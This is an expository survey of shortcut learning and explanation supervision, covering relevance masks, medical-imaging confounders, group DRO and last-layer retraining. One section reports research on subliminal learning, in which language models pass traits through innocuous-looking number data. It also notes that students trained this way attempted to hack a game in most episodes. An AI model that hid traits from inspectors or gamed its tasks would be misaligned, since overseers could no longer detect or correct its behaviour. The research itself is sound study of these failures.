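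Stammer and colleagues gave an ordinary image network perfect relevance masks, which outlined the objects that determine the class, and trained its heat maps to match them. The heat maps improved visibly, but test accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 70.8%. On images that kept the shortcuts, accuracy was above 99% with or without the masks. The masks helped more in CLEVR-Hans7, a version of the dataset with seven classes, where accuracy rose from 84.5% to 89.3%. Some of its class rules depend on the positions of objects, and outlines may be more useful for those.

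To remedy this, Stammer and colleagues moved the feedback from pixels to concepts. One network converts each image into a table that lists every object's shape, size, colour, material and position. A second network predicts the class from the table, and an attribution method scores each entry. An annotator can then mark a cube's colour without marking the whole cube. When Stammer and colleagues supplied the true class rules as the correct explanation, accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 rose from 81.7% to 91.3%.

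This works like a relevance mask over concepts. Someone who states that the class depends on a large cube and a large cylinder has excluded greyness without noticing that the cubes are grey, so the strong form of the claim fails here too. But the annotator needs a table with a separate column for colour, which the first network had learned to fill in from labelled scenes. They also need to know the complete rule. In CLEVR-Hans, anyone who knows it could write a short program to apply it to the table instead of training a second network. People seldom know such a rule for birds or tumours, which is usually why they train a network.

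Stammer and colleagues also tried the single instruction that grey should never matter, which a person does have to notice the shortcut to give. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes are equally large, so the average for the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the exact size of this loss is uncertain. Still, forbidding one piece of evidence can disturb decisions that were previously correct.

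### Better heat maps and changed behaviour

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared several uses of the same relevance masks. They pasted small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags onto photographs of animals and vehicles. The network had to name the pasted item, and the mask was the item's exact outline. The shortcut was either local (a coloured square in the upper-left corner), in the background (a type of background), or global (a colour cast over the whole image). In different versions, it matched the item's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, compared with the 10% expected by chance with ten classes.

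They trained two networks, a ResNet18 and a vision transformer that had already learned from ImageNet, and tested four ways of using the outlines:

- Invariance penalises attribution outside the outline, much like the relevance-mask penalty above.
- Alignment trains the heat map to match the outline.
- Sufficiency adds copies of the training images in which only the item remains, on a plain background, and trains the network to classify them correctly.
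- Uncertainty adds copies with the item covered and trains the network to give all ten classes equal probability.

They also tried all four together. They measured robustness on test images in which the shortcut was random, and chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on those images. Somebody unaware of the shortcut could not have made such images, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

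Even with this help, Invariance and Alignment raised accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on average, although they raised importance mass, the share of attribution inside the outline, by up to 14 points on average. Sufficiency improved the heat maps less but raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average. The table summarises the ResNet18 results for each kind of shortcut.

| Shortcut | Sufficiency | Invariance and Alignment |
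|---|---|---|
| Coloured square | Clear gains in accuracy | Smaller and less consistent gains |
| Background | Clear gains when the shortcut was strong | Smaller and less consistent gains |
| Colour cast | Weak and irregular gains | Small gains, more competitive with Sufficiency |

The pattern makes sense because cutting out a shoe removes the corner square and the background, so the network has to learn from the shoe. But if the whole image has a red cast, the cut-out shoe is still red. Uncertainty was the least reliable method. Combining all four methods helped with some corner squares but often reduced accuracy on images where the shortcut still worked. When the training data had no shortcut, none of the methods made a noteworthy difference.

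Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the trained networks on the item alone and on the shortcut alone. Sufficiency most reliably improved performance on the item relative to the shortcut, again mainly for squares and strong background shortcuts. This is more direct evidence of changed behaviour than a heat map, because it tests what the network can do with each one separately.

One case suggests that training on explanations can make them less useful for finding any shortcut that remains. With the strongest corner square and all four methods combined, the ResNet18 became more accurate on the randomised images, relied more on the item and produced heat maps that highlighted it. But when the researchers altered pixels in the order the heat maps ranked them, the effect on the network's predictions matched the ranking less well than before. They conclude that the explanations had shifted towards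 the item more than the network's behaviour had. An inspector using those heat maps would underestimate how much the square still affected the network's predictions.

All three shortcuts were artificial, and the researchers used only input gradients as explanations during training. Other attribution methods might narrow the gap between how the explanations look and how the model behaves. But their result is consistent with the one on CLEVR-Hans3, where perfect masks improved the heat maps but barely changed accuracy.

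### Altering the masked pixels

Sufficiency works by changing the training images, and Heo and colleagues had already used masks in a similar way. They alter the irrelevant pixels and require the network to keep giving the right answer. For each image, with $m_n$ as its irrelevance mask, training minimises

$$\ell(f(x_n),y_n)+\alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big)$$

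The alteration ε affects only masked pixels and changes each by at most κ. The maximum selects the alteration that harms the prediction most, and α sets how much this worst case counts. Because these alterations can be larger than the tiny changes that an input gradient describes, the method depends less on smoothing the whole model.

Finding the worst alteration exactly is impractical for a neural network, so Heo and colleagues tried averaging over random noise, searching step by step for a harmful alteration, and calculating a guaranteed bound on the harm. The bound works best for small networks. The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of these methods on three datasets.

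| Training | Half-image decoy | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Search for harmful alterations | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Search and gradient penalty together | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The plant masks cover everything except the leaf, so they amount to relevance masks. The task was to recognise a leaf disease, and ordinary networks had learned to use the nutrient solution in the background. Heo and colleagues tested the networks on images with the background replaced by a constant value. They admit that this favours any method that draws a network away from the background. The figures don't measure how well such a method would diagnose leaves in a field.

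They also prove that random noise becomes less effective as the masked region grows. Suppose that D masked pixels each equal the label exactly, while the one core feature equals the label plus noise with variance 1/K. If training adds random noise of variance 1 to each masked pixel, a linear model gives the core feature K/(K + D) of the total weight. With K = 10, that share is 91% for one masked pixel but only 2.4% for 400, because averaging that many pixels cancels most of the noise and lets the model recover the label.

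This matters especially for relevance masks, which usually leave most of the image to be suppressed. The worst alteration is also harder to find in a large region. Combining the search with the gradient penalty seems to make up for this, at least on the decoy images, where half of every picture was irrelevant.

Training with masks can reduce the accuracy of networks that already perform well. On six classes from Salient ImageNet, a collection with human-approved masks for relevant and irrelevant regions, the gradient penalty lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%. The combined method lowered it only to 94.6% and made the network less sensitive to the irrelevant regions.

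### Which form of the claim survives

People can outline the right evidence without knowing the shortcut, and the plant results show that training can make good use of these outlines. The strong claim, that explanation supervision only works on shortcuts people have noticed, therefore does not hold. Tuning the method or testing whether it worked may still require knowing the shortcut.

The weak form still holds, because an outline only marks where the evidence is and can't rule out a shortcut that is also present inside it. For the grey cubes, somebody has to judge that colour is irrelevant or state the rule that makes it so. The same goes for a colour cast or a blur over the whole image. A developer could vary the colour or sharpness of the training images at random, but only after deciding that the task doesn't depend on them. The developer can decide this without having noticed the correlation,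 but does have to think of the property. That may be impossible if the property is a trace of the X-ray machine that no radiologist can see.

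## Why people fail to notice shortcuts

People can miss a shortcut for four reasons. The examples they inspect may not contain it. If the examples do contain it, the explanation may not show that the model uses it. Some shortcuts are invisible to people even when the explanation points to the right place. Others are easy to see, but people mistake them for legitimate evidence. The remedies differ. Inspecting more X-rays helps someone who hasn't yet come across an affected one, but not a radiologist who can't see the trace that a machine left on all of them.

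### Inspecting too few examples

Suppose that a hospital's tag appears on a share p of the training images and that somebody inspects n images at random. The chance that none of them has the tag is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the tag is on 1% of the images, the chance of never seeing it is 37% after inspecting 100 random images and 5% after 300. If the tag is on a fraction p of the images, reducing this chance to 5% takes about 3/p inspections, or 3,000 when the tag is on one image in a thousand.

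These figures are optimistic because they count a single sighting as a discovery, and one tag on one X-ray doesn't look like a pattern. If a person becomes suspicious only at the third tag, the chance that they suspect nothing is 92% after 100 images and 42% after 300.

A shortcut this rare hardly affects average accuracy. But a model that relies on the tag may misclassify most tagged images once the tag stops matching the label, and these errors could become common if a hospital starts tagging all its X-rays.

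Heat maps do not improve these odds, since the heat map of an untagged image has no tag to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who wants to confirm a suspected artefact to choose inputs that contain it and ask for the explanation of the class associated with it, but both choices require already suspecting that artefact.

Every image in Waterbirds has a background, but the background doesn't match the bird in only 5% of training images. Someone who looks at twenty random training images has a 36% chance of seeing only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and might reasonably conclude that this is where the birds live.

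### What explanations show of a planted shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. To test whether explanations would alert her, they needed models with known faults. They used hand X-rays in five age categories, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment they added an artefact to the training images of a single class, either a small tag with the letters MGH, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background.

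Planting an artefact doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, so they calculated a spurious score for each model f:

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with the artefact}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here j is the class that had the artefact in training. The score is the share of images from which the artefact is missing, and which the model assigns to other classes, that switch to class j when the researchers add the artefact. They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every artefact and every class. ("Faulty" and "sound" are plainer names for the two.)

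They then used three measures of reliability, each of which compares two sets of explanations:

- Known-signal detection compares the faulty model's explanations of images that contain the artefact with an ideal explanation, which highlights the artefact and nothing else. High similarity means that the method finds a shortcut when the inspector has the right images.
- Cause for concern compares the faulty model's explanations with the sound model's on images without the artefact. High similarity is bad here, because an inspector who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
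- False alarm compares the two models' explanations on images that do contain the artefact. High similarity means that the sound model may look faulty.

The researchers compared heat maps using SSIM, which measures how alike two pictures look. They describe 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They tested four methods: the input gradient; SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which average or add up many gradients; and Guided Backprop, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The table gives the range over the three datasets.

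| Measure and artefact | First three methods | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection, tag | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Known-signal detection, blur | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Cause for concern, blur | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |
| False alarm, blur | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |

Heat maps found the tag reasonably well when the images contained it, but not the blur. Adebayo and colleagues also conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that heat maps do not reveal an unknown tag. On their own scale, the scores support this only for Guided Backprop. For the other three methods, the similarity between explanations from sound and faulty models was weak or barely above weak, so the explanations differed even on images without the tag.

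Still, low similarity doesn't mean that a heat map reveals the problem. Similarity was generally even lower for the blur, the artefact that heat maps were worst at revealing. None of the three measures compares one sound model with another, and two sound networks with different random starting weights might also produce rather different heat maps. Above all, the engineer has only one model, so she can't compare its heat maps with those of a sound one.

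The heat maps also gave false alarms, which are harder to explain away. Adebayo and colleagues compared the sound model's heat maps of tagged images with the ideal explanation of a faulty model. On the dog photographs, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.81, while the faulty model's own heat maps scored between 0.71 and 0.88. An inspector who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned very little about which model she had. Perhaps a conspicuous tag produces a high gradient whether or not it changes the answer.

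The other two kinds of explanation also depended on what the inspector suspected, but in different ways. TCAV, a concept-based method, measures how strongly a model's score for a class responds to a concept that the user illustrates with example images. For the hand X-rays, the researchers first used bones and joints that a radiologist would examine as the concepts. They found no significant difference between the faulty model and the sound one, possibly in part because there were so few concepts. When they added the tag as a concept, TCAV distinguished the two models. It had trouble with the blur even when they tested for it.

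Influence functions rank training images by how much each affects the model's loss on a given image. For a tagged image, the faulty model's most influential training images tended to be other tagged images, which all came from the same class. An inspector could easily mistake that agreement for a sign of quality, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that it may create "illusory confidence" in the faulty model.

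### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They randomly split the participants into two groups and warned one about possible shortcuts. Participants saw heat maps from SmoothGrad, concept scores from TCAV, influential training images, or only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

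| Explanation | No warning, sound model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, sound model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, because a rating of 3 does not count as rejecting the faulty model. With a warning, only the participants who saw concept-based explanations rejected it.

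The medians can be read as slightly more favorable to the explanations. Among people without a warning, heat maps and concepts each lowered the faulty model's rating by a point and left the sound model's at 4, so they seem to have prompted some doubt about the faulty model specifically. Influential training images lowered both ratings and may just have made people warier. The effect of the warning is also less clear than the 2 suggests. Among people who saw concepts, the warning lowered both ratings equally, so the faulty model stayed one point below the sound one.

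A one-point difference in medians is weak evidence, however. Among people who had a warning but no explanation, the faulty model came out a point ahead of the sound one. Many of the participants were also not the kind of practitioners the paper is about. Fifty-one described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. A radiologist who examines X-rays every day might do better, or might trust the model more when its output seems to match her own judgment.

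### The information in a heat map and the person reading it

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that similarity measures like these are very hard to interpret. They set up a task with hearts, ovals and a planted stripe, then constructed some heat maps to match the output of an ideal method and others from pure noise. The cause-for-concern similarity was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, so the score barely distinguished the two.

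They replaced the human inspector with a classifier. For each of three artefacts (a small square, a vertical stripe and random noise over the whole image), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks. They used explanations from 70 of each to train the classifier to predict from a single explanation whether the network behind it was faulty, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. If the classifier did no better than 50%, the explanations probably contained no usable information about the shortcut. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three artefacts.

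| Explanation | Flat shapes | Rendered 3-D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The classifier succeeded even when the image had no artefact and came from a class unrelated to the artefact. On the 3-D shapes, it was at least 98% accurate on heat maps of these images. Cardozo and colleagues note that a person would see no obvious signal in these heat maps, and conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information that people can't perceive about an unknown shortcut.

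However, the shortcut was "unknown" only in a loose sense. The classifier learned from 140 networks labelled with the correct verdict, and half of them relied on the same artefact it later had to detect. A developer can assemble such a collection only for a shortcut they have already thought of planting, and the engineer with one arthritis model has no labelled networks to train a classifier on.

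The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both sets of results indicate that heat maps of faulty models differ from heat maps of sound ones. The difference becomes useful to someone who can compare many of each. This matters for explanation supervision because annotators are supposed to mark what is wrong with a model, but they usually see only one model at a time.

A heat map can also show the right location and still hide the problem, as with the coloured digits in the previous section. *Mask of Truth*, a study of image networks that read medical scans with parts covered up, describes a naturally occurring case. The network's scores for detecting glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye gave no sign of a shortcut, and the explanations did not show whether there was one.

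### Information that people cannot see

Even a perfect explanation is of little use if the inspector can't perceive what it points to. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from attempts to predict patients' race from medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary image networks on X-rays and scans labeled with the patients' self-reported race. The three chest X-ray collections contained more than 200,000 images each. The table compares the networks' results with those of simpler models that used facts about the patients instead of images. The AUCs are for distinguishing Black patients from the others.

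| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, same collection as in training | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays, a different collection | 0.96–0.98 |
| Mammograms | 0.78–0.81 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64–0.65 |

The obvious candidates therefore explain little of the result. (One figure fits less neatly. When the researchers trained on data with equal rates of disease, the AUC was 0.75. The main text doesn't discuss this, and a smaller training set may be part of the reason.)

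They also tried to find where in the image the information was. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, or any one square of a three-by-three grid made almost no difference, and a single square was usually enough to predict race almost as well as from the whole image. When they covered the regions that heat maps had highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. They also filtered out everything except fine texture, until the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, and the networks still predicted race well. When they instead removed fine detail by shrinking the images to four pixels by four, the predictions were still better than chance.

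No irrelevance mask could handle this, because it would have to cover the whole image, including the lungs. An annotator who marked whatever the heat maps highlighted would leave much of the information in place. Developers of "colorblind" models try to remove sensitive information from them. Gichoya and colleagues similarly think this could be impossible for medical images because the information is so hard to isolate.

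The study is weaker evidence about human perception than people often assume. Gichoya and colleagues write that experts generally cannot identify race from these images, but they base this on a widely held belief among radiologists and do not report testing radiologists. The belief is probably right about images that no longer look like X-rays, but it is less certain for intact ones, where a radiologist might improve with practice and feedback.

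A network that can learn to predict race doesn't necessarily use race to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues take their evidence of differences in diagnostic accuracy between racial groups from earlier studies. Some of these researchers took part in a follow-up study in *Nature Medicine*, which MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024) describes. Everyday AI reports the follow-up's main finding, that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. This would be expected if the models used race as a shortcut, but a correlation across models could have other causes.

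Later studies offer a partial explanation of the signal. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023), Burns, Zaiman and colleagues investigated whether counts of pixels at each shade of grey are enough to predict race. These counts discard all the anatomy, so if they predict race, the signal may partly come from how hospitals expose and process the images. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) supports this explanation. According to its full title, correcting for such parameters also reduces underdiagnosis bias.

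*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks accurately predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate, transferred poorly, and seemed to rely on known confounders. This doesn't overturn the 2022 findings, since ultrasound differs from X-rays, but it suggests that networks predicting "race" in these experiments may often be detecting a combination of more ordinary facts about patients and equipment.

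That would help anyone trying to remove the shortcut, because a hospital can look up a machine's settings without seeing their effect on the image, just as it can look up a patient's race. People can therefore label the examples that have these features, even though nobody can point to the features themselves. The problem also occurs outside images. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Clinicians read those numbers every day, so they presumably miss the pattern rather than the numbers themselves.

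### Beer, beans and knees

Researchers can demonstrate invisible shortcuts by setting a task that has no core feature. In 2024, Hill and colleagues trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an essay on how people talk about AI, reports that their network could predict who avoided refried beans with moderate accuracy. Knees presumably don't show whether someone avoids refried beans, so the network must have used something that happened to correlate with it.

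Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, gives differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site as examples of such confounders. Patients at one clinic may differ in diet from patients at another, so a network that recognises the clinic can predict the diet. The researchers found that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. They tried to remove the confounders but had only marginal success, because the networks learned other hidden patterns instead. The calculation above with two shortcuts gave a similar result.

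The networks' heat maps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls spurious, would not have helped an inspector much. The researchers knew the prediction must be wrong because of what they knew about knees, not because of anything in the images or heat maps. In a real study of arthritis, a heat map that highlighted the joint would look reassuring, and the task would not be absurd enough to make anyone suspicious.

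### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Language models provide a stranger case, in which even reading all the training data doesn't reveal what the model will learn from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described this as subliminal learning. A teacher model with a trait, such as a love of cats, produces data that has no apparent connection with cats, and a student model acquires the trait by training on that data.

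*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the subliminal learning procedure and varies it. The researchers instruct a model to love cats, ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and filter out any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators. They then train a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats, and ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is.

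The effect can be large. When wolves were the favourite, Nief and colleagues found that the share of answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% if the student kept its usual opening prompt, a short text identifying the model. When the prompt identified the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing, the share reached 97.9%.

The experiment shows how little an annotator may be able to do with training data. Someone who had to mark the harmful digits in 10,000 lists of numbers wouldn't know where to begin. A love of wolves isn't strictly a shortcut, though, since it doesn't predict a label.

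*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises research on what the numbers contain. The trait transfers only if teacher and student share a base model, so the pattern may have meaning only to a model with nearly the same parameters. Most of the effect comes from a few "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would have produced different tokens. If researchers mask these positions during training, the trait mostly fails to transfer. A person can therefore build an irrelevance mask, but only by comparing the teacher with one that has a different trait, which again requires a second model and some idea of what to look for.

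*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that subliminal learning is the distillation of a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, the teacher's instruction acts much like such a vector, and the student learns a similar one from the data.

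Nief and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon is an unstable channel for passing on behaviour. They used LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them. The transfer was strongest when the addition was of medium size, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Removing the usual opening prompt cut the share of students' answers that mentioned wolves from 50.4% to 12.9%. A different model, Llama 3.1, showed no transfer. Their conclusion may not cover every case, because Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

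Other results from 2026 suggest that students can pick up more than a favourite animal from their teachers. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters after training on unrelated data, while the best steering vector reached only 48.8%. In another experiment, students trained only on numbers tried to hack a game in 58.3% of episodes. The students never matched their teachers, though, and one of the skills transferred significantly only when the student had access to the teacher's probabilities as well as its output.

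Instead of reading the data, people can test the student for the trait, but they have to know which trait to test for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits transfer together. A teacher that prefers one colour can make the student favour similar colours, sometimes more than the colour the teacher prefers. A tester who knows that the teacher prefers emerald, and asks the student only about emerald, could therefore underestimate what the student has learned.

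### Shortcuts that look legitimate

People may also notice that a model relies on a shortcut and approve of this. Adebayo and colleagues observe that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise, but experts can have good reasons to want evidence that a model then misuses.

One of the X-rays in *Mask of Truth* illustrates this. A radiologist commented that the diagnosis would depend heavily on whether the image was AP (the beam passed through the chest from front to back) or PA (back to front). The direction matters because the heart looks larger in an AP image. But the letters can also indicate a portable machine, as with the "AP Portable" images above. A model can therefore use them to correct its estimate of the heart's size, or as a sign that the patient is too ill to stand. The heat map might highlight the letters in both cases, so a radiologist could approve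 it in the belief that the model was correcting for heart size when it was actually using the letters as a sign of illness.

Detecting hate speech raises a similar difficulty. Words that name a religion, nationality or other group are common in hateful posts, and annotators asked to highlight what makes a post hateful may well include them because they identify the target. People who describe the abuse they have received use the same words. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) warns that promoting such identity terms as features can lead a model to flag these people's harmless posts. The study used posts that people edited to change the label, not words that they highlighted, so it is only indirect evidence about relevance masks. But the same problem should arise with masks, because a mask that includes the group's name exempts it from the penalty and penalises the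 rest of the post, which may contain the words that distinguish a report of abuse from abuse.

In this situation, explanation supervision can leave the model worse than no supervision would. If annotators penalise one shortcut and approve another, the model comes to rely more on the approved one, as it did on the unnoticed one in the earlier calculation. The annotators would also see the heat maps move towards the evidence they approved, which would look like success.

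Asking people to write out their reasons does not reliably keep a model from relying on shortcuts. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) tested language models trained on human-written explanations to give a reason with each answer. Whether this made them more robust to shortcuts depended on the model, the task and the content of the explanations. The result does not show that the people who wrote the explanations endorsed any shortcuts.

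An annotator who has mistakenly approved a shortcut needs to see cases where it misleads, such as an AP image of a healthy patient or a victim's post that the model has flagged as hateful. More typical examples won't correct the mistake, because the shortcut works in most of them. A clearer heat map will only confirm that the model is using the evidence the annotator approved.

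## Group DRO and last-layer retraining: labelling the shortcut instead of explaining it

People who can't point to a shortcut can sometimes label the examples that have it. Group DRO and last-layer retraining use these labels instead of masks or explanations.

Group DRO needs group labels but no annotations about explanations, although people sometimes describe it as annotation-free. Sagawa and colleagues assume that every training example comes with a group as well as a label. Waterbirds therefore needs 4,795 group labels for the training images, plus more for the validation images used to choose the settings. Liu and colleagues call such labels expensive. To label toxic online comments, for example, annotators would have to record every demographic identity that each comment mentions.

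### Training for the worst group

DRO stands for distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the worst distribution in some chosen set. If the set is very broad, the model ends up preparing for implausible conditions. Sagawa and colleagues restrict it to mixtures of the groups. The share of waterbirds on land may change to anything, but the pictures within that group stay of the same kind. The worst mixture always consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so training looks for

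$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\,\max_{g}\,\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group g.

If the loss counts errors, a classifier that uses only the background has a lower ERM loss than one that errs on 10% of every group, because it misclassifies only 5% of the Waterbirds training images. Its group DRO loss is higher, because it misclassifies every image in the two minority groups.

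Training on whichever group is currently worst turned out to be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues shift the emphasis gradually. Each group has a weight $q_g$, and the weights add up to 1. When training reaches an example from group g, it makes the update

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta\,\ell(\theta;x,y)}$$

and rescales all the weights. It then adjusts the model in proportion to the group's new weight. The constant η sets how fast the weights move. If it is 0.01, and the loss stays at 1.5 in one group and 0.1 in the other three, then after 100 updates per group the worst group has $e^{1.4}$ = 4.1 times the weight of each of the others, or 57% of the total. In practice the extra weight brings that group's loss down, and another group may become the worst. The model never receives the group as an input, so new images don't need group labels.

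A simpler use of the same labels is to sample every group equally often. The table gives worst-group accuracy for both methods, from experiments by Sagawa and colleagues.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Groups sampled equally often | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling achieved most of the gain, so knowing the groups seems to matter more there than the exact objective. On the sentence pairs, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group.

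Liu and colleagues compare the same group DRO results with their own ERM networks, which they tuned for worst-group accuracy. The ERM networks reached 72.6% on that measure on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, so group DRO improved it by 19 and 42 points. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 92.9% on CelebA.

### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

A network that has memorised every training image has almost no loss in any group, so its largest group loss is almost zero too. ERM and group DRO then have no reason to prefer different networks. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to this point with the usual settings, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group of CelebA. (They describe the two methods as performing similarly on all three datasets, but on Waterbirds group DRO was ahead by 76.9% to 60.0%.)

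The objective starts to matter once the network can no longer fit all the training data. Sagawa and colleagues prevented that fit either by raising weight decay from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, or by stopping training early.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
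| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The same restrictions made ERM worse. A network that can't fit every training image keeps its average loss lowest by misclassifying the smallest group, which group DRO prevents. Weight decay seemed to account for much of the improvement in some of the mask experiments, but here it helped only when combined with group labels.

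The model also overfits most on the smallest groups. With strong weight decay, accuracy on waterbirds on land was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. With C = 2, the value that did best on validation images, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. With C = 4, the small groups gained at the expense of the large ones. Choosing C also requires group labels for the validation images, because they are needed to measure worst-group accuracy.

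### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether the whole network needs correcting. The last layer of an image network weights the features from earlier layers and combines them into an answer. If those features already represent the bird, changing the last layer's weights may be enough.

Their best evidence is the network from the opening section that was trained without any minority images. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94% when it was tested on plain grey backgrounds, where a network trained with balanced backgrounds did only slightly better (94.7%). The first network had learned to recognise the bird even though the background predicted the label just as well in its training images.

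Removing the shortcut from an image is an imperfect test because the blank area can itself affect the network's answer. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tried to recover the core feature from the network's features. They made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and the core feature, which was harder to recognise, in the bottom half. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on the worst group. They then froze each network and fitted a logistic regression to its features, using balanced images. This recovered the core feature with high accuracy when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing. With cars and trucks, it worked well only if the top digit didn't match the label in at least 1% of the training images. These networks hadn't been pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining can't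 fully explain the Waterbirds result.

The method that follows from this has three steps:

1. Train the network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Freeze the earlier layers and discard the last one.
3. Fit a new last layer, which is a logistic regression, on a small set with equally many examples from each group.

Kirichenko and colleagues built the small set from labelled validation images, keeping all of the smallest group and drawing the same number from each of the others. They retrained the last layer on ten such sets and averaged the weights. An L1 penalty drops features that don't help. It can also amplify a shortcut, as mentioned in the first section, but in a balanced set the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

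They used the three datasets above and CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

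Retraining only the last layer does about as well as group DRO, except on MultiNLI. It also needs fewer group labels, since it uses only those in the validation set, which for Waterbirds has about 1,200 images. Group DRO uses that set too, but only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with group-labelled data should train the model on it.

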